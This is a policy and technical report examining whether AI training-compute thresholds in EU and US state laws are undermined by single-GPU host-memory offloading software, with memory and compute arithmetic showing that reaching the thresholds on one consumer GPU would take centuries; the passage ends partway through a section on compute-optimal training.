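# Do training-compute thresholds still work if one consumer GPU can train a very large model?

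## What training-compute thresholds count and why laws use them

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations written into a law. Developers who use more operations than that to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model take on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents to a government office. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher.

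Governments began setting training-compute thresholds in 2023, when a few companies trained the most advanced models in data centres full of specialised chips. However, some training software lets a single consumer graphics card train models far too large to fit in its memory. Part of the case for thresholds is that training needs a large amount of hardware, so this software raises the question of whether they still work.

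### Operations, speed and memory

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next word of a text. Developers split the training text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. During training, the computer runs tokens forward through the model, compares the predictions with the real text, and then works backward to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, starts with random parameters and repeats this process over a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on much less data.

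Almost all of the work of training a model is multiplication and addition. One such step on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations used to train the model. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s; one TFLOPS is 10^12 operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a speed of 312 TFLOPS, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs for a week. Legal thresholds apply to the total number of operations, regardless of how fast they are performed.

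Developers can estimate the count before they switch anything on. For most language models a short formula is enough:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number used per token.

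The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is about 7.5 × 10^22 operations (6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12), less than a hundredth of the EU threshold and less than a thousandth of the American one. Another model on the Commission's list has only 600 million parameters, but its 36 trillion tokens bring it to 1.3 × 10^23 operations, well above the larger model. One reason the Commission gives for counting operations is that a single number covers both the size of the model and the amount of data, so the law needs one threshold instead of two.

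A developer can also estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reach. For one model in the guidelines, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 TFLOPS, give about 6.5 × 10^23 operations, assuming the chips reach 50% of that peak. The Commission accepts either method within a 30% margin of error.

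Neither formula includes memory, which is a separate constraint. Logic chips perform operations, and memory chips store the numbers those operations use. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most AI training, has its own memory, which is fast, small and expensive. The computer's ordinary memory, called host memory, is slower but larger and cheaper per byte. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a consumer GPU from 2020, holds 24 gigabytes. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training requires storing several more numbers for each parameter. Developers have usually spread such models over a cluster of many chips with fast connections between them. The alternative relevant to home computers is host-memory offloading, in which software keeps the model and its training data structures in host memory and moves each part to the GPU only while the GPU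 works on it.

Training software designed to use less memory often discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed. The Commission's guidelines do not require developers to count these extra operations, so saving memory this way does not bring a model closer to the legal threshold.

### What each line triggers

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the classification rule in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, if it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train. The duties fall on the provider, whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market. A provider can be a company or a private individual, and can give the model away, as long as the release is part of a commercial activity.

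The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Developers allocate computing time well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before pre-training begins, and notification can be due before the model exists. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. A provider may seek an exemption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced despite its training compute. The provider must prove this, the duties continue while the Commission decides, and safety measures it has added are not grounds for exemption.

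A model below the threshold can still be subject to these duties, because the Commission can designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The annex that guides this decision, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute as separate criteria.

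The Commission also uses a much lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model able to generate language, images or video is general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the legal power to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also change the 10^25 figure as technology advances. In April, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass that figure within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to an update (*AI model providers' outdated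 regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, set the first such threshold in the United States. It required companies to tell the federal government about the development of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected the finished parameters from theft, and share the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the states have set the thresholds since.

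California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who starts a training run intending to use that much compute is already a frontier developer.

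Most people who might cross California's threshold would face fairly light duties. A frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must also not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which in the statute means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage.

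Heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. An individual who crossed 10^26 operations at home would face only the lighter duties.

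New York and Illinois repeat California's definitions almost word for word, including the $500 million figure. New York's act was broader at first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with a memorandum criticising its lack of specificity, and amendments in 2026 aligned it with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. However, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its summary *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), puts the start of many of the Illinois act's duties in 2028. In December 2026, only the EU's and California's thresholds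 are in force.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state (large developers) | None | Every two years | Every year |
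| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require such an audit. New York's act allows civil penalties only against large frontier developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

All three states rely mainly on disclosure. John Bailey defends that choice in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. None of the four laws forbids a training run above its threshold, though New York and Illinois will require the largest developers to have a disclosure statement on file. None of the four thresholds depends on the type or number of chips, the amount of memory or where the training happens.

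All four laws count the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning as well as pre-training. The EU's count is the broadest. It also includes the compute a provider uses to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, unless that data is public. If the provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The EU excludes tests of the finished model and experiments whose results the provider discards.

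Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training compute. In the cases they knew of in 2024, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the pre-training compute, and at most about 14%. Many people may also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which makes it hard to keep a running total.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Heim and Koessler's case for training compute starts from its correlation with risk. Research on scaling laws has found that a model's error in predicting text falls predictably as training compute increases. Models that predict text better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, either because somebody misuses them or because more people depend on them when they fail. Each of these relationships is weaker than the one before, and Heim and Koessler accept that other measures track risk more closely. For instance, a regulator could test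 what a model can do or count its users.

Testing a model requires that it already exist, and counting its users requires that it be released. But a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, using the planned numbers of parameters and training tokens. A regulator who learns of the model then can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, that would come too late after release.

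Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. A company that rents out computing power knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and Heim and Koessler point out that it can confirm the total without disclosing the customer's proprietary details. They add that the measure is hard to cheat because, with a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but Heim and Koessler expect this to happen gradually. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

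California's legislature reasoned similarly in SB 53. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise on whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, but how well outsiders can verify it depends on who owns the machines.

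Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. They expect some harmless models to fall above a threshold and some dangerous ones below it, so they want it used as an initial filter rather than a measure of risk. A model that crosses the threshold comes to the regulator's attention, and its developer has to investigate what it can do. The results should then determine which safety measures the model needs. In their view, a law may impose precautions based on compute alone if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary.

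The EU's law follows this pattern fairly closely. Recital 111, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, describes the figure as an "initial threshold" that creates a presumption, and calls for capability tests to supplement it. California's legislators went further and wrote in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

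Later writers are more doubtful about how much the filter catches. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still regards thresholds as a useful pre-screen but rejects them as a complete system of regulation, in part because small, efficient models can now do on consumer hardware what once needed a data centre. This concern is about running finished models on such hardware, and offloading extends it to training.

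### The argument under test

The argument that offloading undermines the thresholds has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Thresholds work because training a capable model needs GPU capacity that regulators can see.
2. Host-memory offloading lets one consumer GPU train a model of 100 billion parameters.
3. A model that large is a capable one.
4. Regulators cannot see a home computer.

Therefore, training-compute thresholds lose force.

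The conclusion depends on all four premises. Premise 1 draws on the part of Heim and Koessler's case about outside checks and makes it the main reason thresholds work. Premise 2 is a technical claim about software and memory. Premise 3 connects the number of parameters to what a model can do. Premise 4 rests on the fact that people who train on their own machines have no computing supplier to report on them.

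A threshold could lose force in two ways. Someone might train a model at home using more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations without anyone noticing, so the legal duties would apply but nobody would enforce them. Or someone might build a capable model at home with fewer operations than the threshold, so the duties would not apply even if a regulator knew about it.

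## How a GPU can train a model larger than its own memory

Premise 2 is that host-memory offloading lets one consumer GPU train a model of 100 billion parameters. MegaTrain, free software that Zhengqing Yuan and three colleagues released in 2026, has trained a model of 120 billion parameters on a single GPU. But that GPU was a data-centre chip in a server with 1.5 terabytes (TB) of host memory, about six times as much as a consumer computer can hold. The largest model that MegaTrain's developers report training on a consumer card has 14 billion parameters, although other software has trained larger models on such cards.

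### What fills memory during training

A language model is a stack of layers, usually several dozen, each with its own parameters. Text passes through the layers in order, with each layer working on the previous one's output. *Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026) describes what must be stored to train such a stack. Its system is MegaTrain's immediate predecessor and has the same layout.

| Data | What it is | Bytes per parameter |
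|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The numbers that make up the model | 2 |
| Gradients | For each parameter, how the error would change if the parameter changed | 2 |
| Optimizer state | Running averages of earlier gradients | 8 |
| Activations | The intermediate results of each layer | Depends on the amount of text |

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Most developers use one called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Adam takes larger steps where the gradients are steady and smaller ones where they fluctuate. Each average is a 32-bit number, which takes up four bytes, while the parameters and gradients are 16-bit numbers of two bytes each. For a model with P parameters, the minimum host memory is therefore:

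M = P × (2 + 2 + 4 + 4) = 12 × P bytes

A model of 100 billion parameters needs at least 1.2 TB, and one of 120 billion needs 1.44 TB. The training text and the software's working space add to these totals.

Many training programs need more than 12 bytes per parameter because they also keep a 32-bit master copy of the parameters. A 16-bit number is often too coarse to register the tiny change made in a single step. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) includes this copy and counts 16 bytes per parameter. NVIDIA's *Theoretical Memory Estimator* uses 18 for training that does not split the optimizer state between chips. Yang and Wen's system, SlideFormer, needs only about 12 because it keeps the master copy and Adam's averages for the whole model but holds the 16-bit parameters and gradients for only one layer at a time.

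MegaTrain saves the same four bytes by keeping no master copy. The project's code page, DLYuanGod's *MegaTrain*, describes the training as "full-precision", but engineers would usually call this layout mixed precision, the term Yuan and colleagues use for Horizon-LM.

The memory that activations take up depends on how much text the GPU processes at once and on the number and width of the layers. For the largest models and long texts, activations routinely take up more memory than the parameters and optimizer state combined, according to PyTorch's *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* (2026). Recomputing activations in the backward pass instead of storing them requires about 30% more computation but saves more than 80% of the activation memory, according to Yang and Wen.

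### One training step

A GPU works on one layer at a time, so it needs only that layer's parameters. For example, a model with 32 billion parameters in 64 layers has about half a billion per layer. At two bytes each, a layer takes up about 1 gigabyte (GB), while the whole model takes up 64 GB. MegaTrain treats the GPU as a calculator through which the layers pass. A training step goes as follows:

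1. The software copies the first layer's parameters from host memory to the GPU. The GPU applies them to a batch of text, and the software then frees the space and brings in the next layer.
2. Every few layers, the software saves the activations as a checkpoint. It discards the rest.
3. After the last layer, the GPU calculates the error in the model's predictions.
4. The GPU then works backward through the model in blocks of a few layers. For each block, it starts from the nearest checkpoint and runs the layers forward again to rebuild the missing activations.
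5. Within the block, the software copies in each layer's parameters again, and the GPU calculates that layer's gradients. The software sends them to host memory straight away and frees the space.
6. The computer's main processor, the CPU, uses Adam to update the parameters in host memory. The optimizer state never goes to the GPU.

Standard training software records all the calculations in the forward pass so that it can retrace them in reverse. This approach is designed for parameters and activations that stay on the GPU. MegaTrain replaces the record with a fixed schedule of copying, calculating and releasing.

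With this method, the GPU memory a model needs depends on its widest layer, the spacing of the checkpoints and the batch size, not on the number of layers. Yuan and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of layers from 28 (7.6 billion parameters) to 180 (43 billion) while keeping their width the same. The GPU memory set aside for the model stayed at 3.83 GB, and speed fell by a fifth, from 284 to 227 TFLOPS. Host memory rose with the number of layers and reached 418 GB.

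Wider layers need more GPU memory. In a second test, Yuan and colleagues made the layers of a four-layer model five times wider, and the same allocation grew from 3.83 GB to 53.6 GB. A 24 GB consumer card could not hold layers that wide, no matter how much host memory the computer had.

### Keeping the GPU busy

The drawback of offloading is that data must cross the slow connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) reports that an RTX 4090, Nvidia's top consumer card of 2022, reads its own memory at about 1 TB per second but exchanges data with the computer at 64 GB per second. If the GPU waited for each layer to arrive, it would be idle for much of each training step.

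MegaTrain avoids most of the waiting by double buffering. It reserves two spaces on the GPU, each large enough for one layer. While the GPU calculates with the layer in one space, the software copies the next layer into the other, and then the spaces swap roles. At the same time, gradients are copied back to host memory through a separate set of reusable buffers. Turning off double buffering reduced the speed by 31%, from 266 to 183 TFLOPS, whereas removing the gradient buffers reduced it only to 258 TFLOPS.

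With double buffering, the GPU avoids waiting for copies only if it spends at least as long calculating with one layer as the software spends copying the next. Copying time depends on the layer's size. Calculating time also grows with the number of tokens in the batch, so offloading works best with large batches.

Yang and Wen measured this effect on an RTX 4090 while fine-tuning a model with 14 billion parameters. With batches of 16 text sequences, the backward calculation for a layer took 170 milliseconds, but sending the gradients out and updating the parameters took 197 milliseconds, so the GPU had to wait. With batches of 32, the calculation took 340 milliseconds and the transfer and update took 220 milliseconds, so they could finish while the GPU was still calculating.

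In MegaTrain's RTX 3090 results, copying takes little time compared with the full training step. A 14-billion-parameter model takes up about 28 GB, and the card's connection carries at most 16 GB per second, so copying the whole model takes slightly under two seconds. In each step the software moves the parameters in twice and the gradients out once, which takes five or six seconds in total. But a step covers three sequences of 8,192 tokens, and at the measured speed of 341 tokens per second it lasts about 72 seconds. Copying is not the main limit on that machine, so a faster connection alone would help little.

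### Offloading systems since 2021

Offloading is older than the current debate about thresholds. Researchers presented ZeRO-Offload in 2021, and it became part of DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library of training software. It moves the optimizer state to host memory and has the CPU update the parameters. The GPU still needs room for the parameters, gradients and activations, which limits the size of the model. In Yang and Wen's tests, ZeRO-Offload could train models with at most 8 billion parameters.

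Offloading also leaves the GPU idle for part of each step. In *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation*, Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-2 with ZeRO-Offload and found the GPU idle for about a third of the time. Its average utilisation was 63%, compared with more than 80% at every step when the whole model stayed on the GPU.

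ZeRO-Infinity, also from 2021, added solid-state disks as a third place to store data. Microsoft's *ZeRO-Infinity and DeepSpeed* promotes it for models with tens of trillions of parameters and for hardware ranging from a single GPU to supercomputers with thousands. Both systems came out of work on training with many GPUs, and Yang and Wen argue that the parts that coordinate multiple GPUs waste time and memory when there is only one.

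Later developers designed their software for one GPU from the start. In 2025, Changyue Liao and colleagues presented Ratel, which uses disks to help fine-tune a 100-billion-parameter model on a consumer GPU. Horizon-LM followed in February 2026 and MegaTrain in April. The last two have the same lead author, nearly the same design and many identical measurements, so they amount to one body of evidence.

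Horizon-LM was much faster than older systems in its developers' tests. On a server with an A100, it trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 122 TFLOPS. ZeRO-3, a later part of DeepSpeed that also offloads parameters, reached 10 TFLOPS on the same machine, and Gemini, an offloading tool from the Colossal-AI project, reached 15. Both ran out of memory at 32 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues, who developed Horizon-LM, ran and tuned all of these tests, and such large gaps probably depend in part on the settings. With smaller models that fit easily in GPU memory, ordinary software was often faster than Horizon-LM.

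Other groups have since built systems along similar lines:

- DeepSpeed's *Latest News* lists SuperOffload, released in October 2025 for "superchips", which combine a CPU and a GPU with a very fast connection between them.
- Schultheis and Alistarh's LLMQ, from December 2025, trains a 7-billion-parameter model on a mid-range gaming card with 16 GB of memory. It can do much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which makes training up to about 60% faster.
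- SlideFormer, which Yang and Wen presented in July 2026, updates each layer on the CPU while the GPU is still working backward through the others.
- Yao and colleagues' MemFerry lets the GPU calculate directly on some layers in host memory without copying them first. It trains up to 1.68 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload, and a version that also offloads gradients fits models up to 1.52 times as large.

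More than one group now works on single-GPU offloading, so a regulator could not expect the technique to disappear if one project ended.

### What MegaTrain trained on each machine

Most of the largest results come from data-centre hardware. The table combines the measurements for Horizon-LM and MegaTrain.

| GPU | GPU memory | Host memory | Largest model trained | Speed with a 14-billion-parameter model |
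|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (data centre) | 141 GB | 1.5 TB | 120 billion | Not tested |
| GH200 (data centre) | 96 GB | About 500 GB | 43 billion | 264 TFLOPS |
| A100 (data centre) | 80 GB | 600 GB | 32 billion | 122 TFLOPS |
| RTX A6000 (workstation) | 48 GB | 251 GB | 14 billion | 57 TFLOPS |
| RTX 3090 (consumer) | 24 GB | 251 GB | 14 billion | 30 TFLOPS |

The 120-billion-parameter model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. All the experts need space in memory, so the model shows how much the software can hold, but it requires far less computation than an ordinary model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token. The largest ordinary model in the tests had 72 billion parameters and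 also ran on the H200.

On Nvidia's GH200 superchip, training speed held up well as models grew and was still above 250 TFLOPS with a 32-billion-parameter model. The project's code page gives about 259 TFLOPS for the same size on an H100. It also lists a 397-billion-parameter model as supported. At 12 bytes per parameter, training that model would take almost 4.8 TB of host memory.

The RTX 3090 was much slower. It reached 33 TFLOPS (1,792 tokens per second) with a 3-billion-parameter model, 35 TFLOPS (768 tokens per second) with 7 billion parameters, and 30 TFLOPS (341 tokens per second) with 14 billion. The card's nominal peak is 142 TFLOPS. The measured TFLOPS figures come from the standard formula for training compute, which doesn't count the work of recomputing activations.

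LLMQ, a different training program, trains a 14-billion-parameter model on one RTX 4090 at 1,300 tokens per second with 16-bit numbers, and at 2,000 when it does most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. That is four to six times the speed of MegaTrain on the older card, although part of the difference comes from the newer card.

The evidence that MegaTrain and Horizon-LM train models correctly comes from fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues trained models on 70% of MetaMathQA, a set of about 395,000 mathematical problems with answers, and tested how often the models gave the exact answer to the remaining 30%.

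| Software | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.5% | 37.6% |
| ZeRO-3 with offloading | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| ZeRO-Infinity | 89.0% | 92.4% |
| Horizon-LM | 89.0% | 92.5% |

The near-identical scores suggest that streaming layers in and out does not corrupt the training. This is expected because the software changes where the numbers are stored and leaves the arithmetic almost unchanged. But Yuan and colleagues did not compare scores at 72 or 120 billion parameters, where they measured only speed and memory. They also did not test pre-training, which takes far more steps and gives small numerical errors more time to build up.

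Schultheis and Alistarh did pre-train a model on four consumer RTX 4090s, but on a much smaller scale, with 1.5 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens. They found that the error fell almost identically with 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

### Why MegaTrain needs less than 12 bytes

MegaTrain's measured memory use is below the minimum of 12 bytes per parameter. At that minimum, the 14-billion-parameter model on the RTX 3090 would need at least 168 GB of host memory, but it used only 104 GB, or about seven bytes per parameter. The code page lists 327 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model on the H100, or about ten bytes per parameter, and the 43-billion-parameter model on the GH200 also used about ten.

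Two savings would explain these figures. If the software returns gradients through a few reusable buffers and never stores a full set, it needs ten bytes instead of twelve. Getting to seven also requires a smaller optimizer state. MegaTrain uses DeepSpeed's CPU version of Adam, which keeps 32-bit averages by default but has a setting to turn that off.

LLMQ stores Adam's averages as 16-bit numbers, and Schultheis and Alistarh calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model then needs about 54 GB of host memory. MegaTrain used 56.7 GB for a model of that size on the RTX 3090. Because these totals are close, MegaTrain's runs on that card probably used 16-bit averages too.

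The difference matters for premise 2 because it changes how large a model fits on a home computer. Yang and Wen give 256 GB as the most host memory that consumer systems currently take. That is enough for about 21 billion parameters at 12 bytes each, 25 billion at 10 bytes, or 36 billion at 7 bytes. Even at 7 bytes, a model of 100 billion parameters would need 700 GB.

### Can a consumer GPU train 100 billion parameters?

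There are two ways to close the gap between 256 GB and what a 100-billion-parameter model needs. One is to put the consumer card in a machine with as much memory as a server. Yang and Wen report that their system, SlideFormer, can fine-tune models of more than 123 billion parameters on a single RTX 4090. On a desktop computer with 256 GB, its limit is 90 billion, even when it also stores data on disk, so the larger models need more host memory than a home computer can take.

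The other way is to store part of the data on solid-state disks, which are cheaper than host memory but much slower. SlideFormer can move the optimizer state and the activations to disk, which cuts its host memory use by 60–80% but makes training 30–50% slower. Speed rises almost in proportion to the number of disks, because the disks are the bottleneck. Yang and Wen kept the parameters in host memory because the GPU needs them in every pass and would otherwise have to wait for the disks. On their 256 GB desktop, SlideFormer could fine-tune models of up to 24 billion parameters without losing speed.

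Evidence on Ratel is more mixed. MegaTrain reports that Ratel's published code reached only 2 TFLOPS on a GH200 with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 11 TFLOPS with 14 or 32 billion parameters. It suggests that the disks probably limited the speed. This was a competitor's test on hardware the competitor chose, so it is weak evidence of how fast Ratel would run on a machine built for it.

Yang and Wen also tested LoHan, a system from the same group as Ratel, described in a paper with an almost identical title. LoHan supports only models of the GPT-2 type. Its developers also tested it with a simpler measure of error than the usual one, which needs less GPU memory but is impractical for real language tasks. When Yang and Wen fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model in the standard way on an RTX 4090, SlideFormer was faster than LoHan and needed less than half as much GPU memory.

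Offloading makes the hardware much less expensive, but most of the remaining cost is host memory. Fitting 1.2 TB into GPU memory alone would take 15 H100s with 80 GB each, or $450,000 at the $30,000 per chip that Schultheis and Alistarh quote. They list an RTX 4090 at about $2,000, but its owner would also need a server-class computer that accepts more than a terabyte of memory, and memory prices rose in 2026. A typical server shares about 1.5 TB among eight H200s, so the machine in MegaTrain's largest test had an unusually large amount of memory for one GPU.

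Premise 2 is therefore partly true. One consumer GPU can run training steps on a model of 100 billion parameters if the computer has as much memory as a server, and a well-equipped desktop with fast disks can handle a model nearly as large. The demonstrations at this size were either fine-tuning or short runs to measure speed, and none pre-trained such a model. How long pre-training would take depends on the number of operations, which offloading does not reduce.

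## How long one GPU would take to reach a legal threshold

At the speed MegaTrain reached on an RTX 3090, one card would need about 10,500 years to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would take about 105,000 years. Offloading lets a larger model fit on the machine, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations needed to train that model or make the chip perform them faster.

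### What offloading changes

The memory needed to store a model and its optimizer state depends on the number of parameters, not on the amount of training text. The number of operations, which is all the legal thresholds count, also depends on the amount of text, because the computer repeats the calculation for every token.

A model that needs little memory can still take a lot of compute to train. The 600-million-parameter model on the European Commission's list of examples takes up about 7 GB during training, which fits on an RTX 3090 without offloading. But at 30 TFLOPS, the card would need about 136 years to perform the 1.3 × 10^23 operations used to train it.

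### Years to each threshold

The time a chip needs (T) is the number of operations (C) divided by its speed (S):

T = C / S

MegaTrain trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the RTX 3090 at 30.2 TFLOPS, or 3.02 × 10^13 operations per second. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the card performs about 9.5 × 10^20 operations a year if it never stops. At that rate, it would take about 10,500 years to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. The GH200, a data-centre chip, performs about 7.9 × 10^21 operations a year at 250 TFLOPS and would need about 1,270 years.

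The fastest consumer card in December 2026 is Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs $6,500 according to TechSpot's *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026). A leaker claims that its successor might not arrive until 2028 (Ahmed, 2026, *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*). HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists a peak of 209.5 TFLOPS for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Training runs reach only part of a chip's peak, so the table's times for this card are minimums. At half its peak, the card would need about 3,000 years to reach the EU threshold.

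| GPU | Speed | Years to 10^23 | Years to 10^25 | Years to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 30 TFLOPS (measured) | 105 | 10,500 | 105,000 |
| RTX 4090 | 168 TFLOPS (measured, mostly 8-bit) | 19 | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 TFLOPS (16-bit peak) | 15 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| GH200 | 250 TFLOPS (measured) | 13 | 1,270 | 12,700 |

The RTX 4090's speed is calculated from the 2,000 tokens per second that LLMQ reached with a 14-billion-parameter model. The table includes a column for 10^23 operations because the Commission treats that figure as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Every chip in the table would take more than a decade to reach even this much lower figure.

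Chips calculate faster with numbers stored in fewer bits, and the Commission's guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their precision. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second. HMC Tech's list shows that this speed applies to 4-bit numbers, in a mode where the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Even if a training run could sustain that speed, one card would take about 95 years to reach the EU threshold and 945 years to reach the American one.

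Long texts can also raise the speed, because comparing each token with the others adds arithmetic without adding parameters to copy. On the GH200, MegaTrain reached 407 TFLOPS with texts of 512,000 tokens. At that speed, 10^25 operations would take about 780 years.

To perform 10^25 operations in a year, a chip would have to sustain about 317,000 TFLOPS, roughly 1,500 times the RTX 5090's 16-bit peak. So nobody will cross a threshold unnoticed by pre-training a model on one home GPU. Pooling many GPUs could shorten the time, but then the developer again needs a lot of hardware.

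### A real training run

These calculations can be checked against GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model that MegaTrain trained. According to OpenAI's model card, its original training run took 2.1 million H100-hours. That is about 240 years on a single H100, or about three months on a cluster of 1,000. A smaller version with about 20 billion parameters took roughly a tenth as many H100-hours, or about 25 years on one chip.

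These times come from the hours OpenAI reported, but estimating the number of operations requires an assumption about the speed of the chips. If the chips reached half of their 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOPS, as the Commission assumes in a similar example, the run took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so training in that format would bring the total to about 7.5 × 10^24. Both estimates are below the EU threshold, which is the lower of the two legal thresholds, so the run probably reached neither. One person with one H100 would need more than two centuries to repeat it.

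### Why mixture-of-experts models need fewer operations

Training GPT-OSS-120B took far fewer operations than its size suggests because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its experts for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page lists 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. Training therefore takes about 3.1 × 10^10 operations per token (6 × 5.1 billion). An ordinary, or dense, model of the same size would take about 23 times as many.

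This makes mixture-of-experts models the best case for someone training a very large model at home. Pre-training a model of this design on 2.3 trillion tokens would require about 7.2 × 10^22 operations. That would take about nine years at the GH200's measured speed, or 75 years at the RTX 3090's.

With offloading, the real times would probably be longer. The tokens in a large batch use different experts, so the software has to copy nearly all 117 billion parameters to the GPU in each pass. But the GPU does only about 4% as much calculation as it would for a dense model of the same size, so it is much harder to finish the copying while the GPU is still calculating. The resulting model would have had much less training than OpenAI's, which took about 50 times as many operations if the 3.7 × 10^24 estimate is right.

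### Is a very large model a capable one?

Premise 3 is that a model with 100 billion parameters is capable, but a model's abilities also depend on how much training it gets. With a fixed number of operations, a larger model has fewer for each parameter, so it has to train on less text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind looked for the best balance between model size and the amount of training text in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that the two should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Training with this balance is called compute-optimal.

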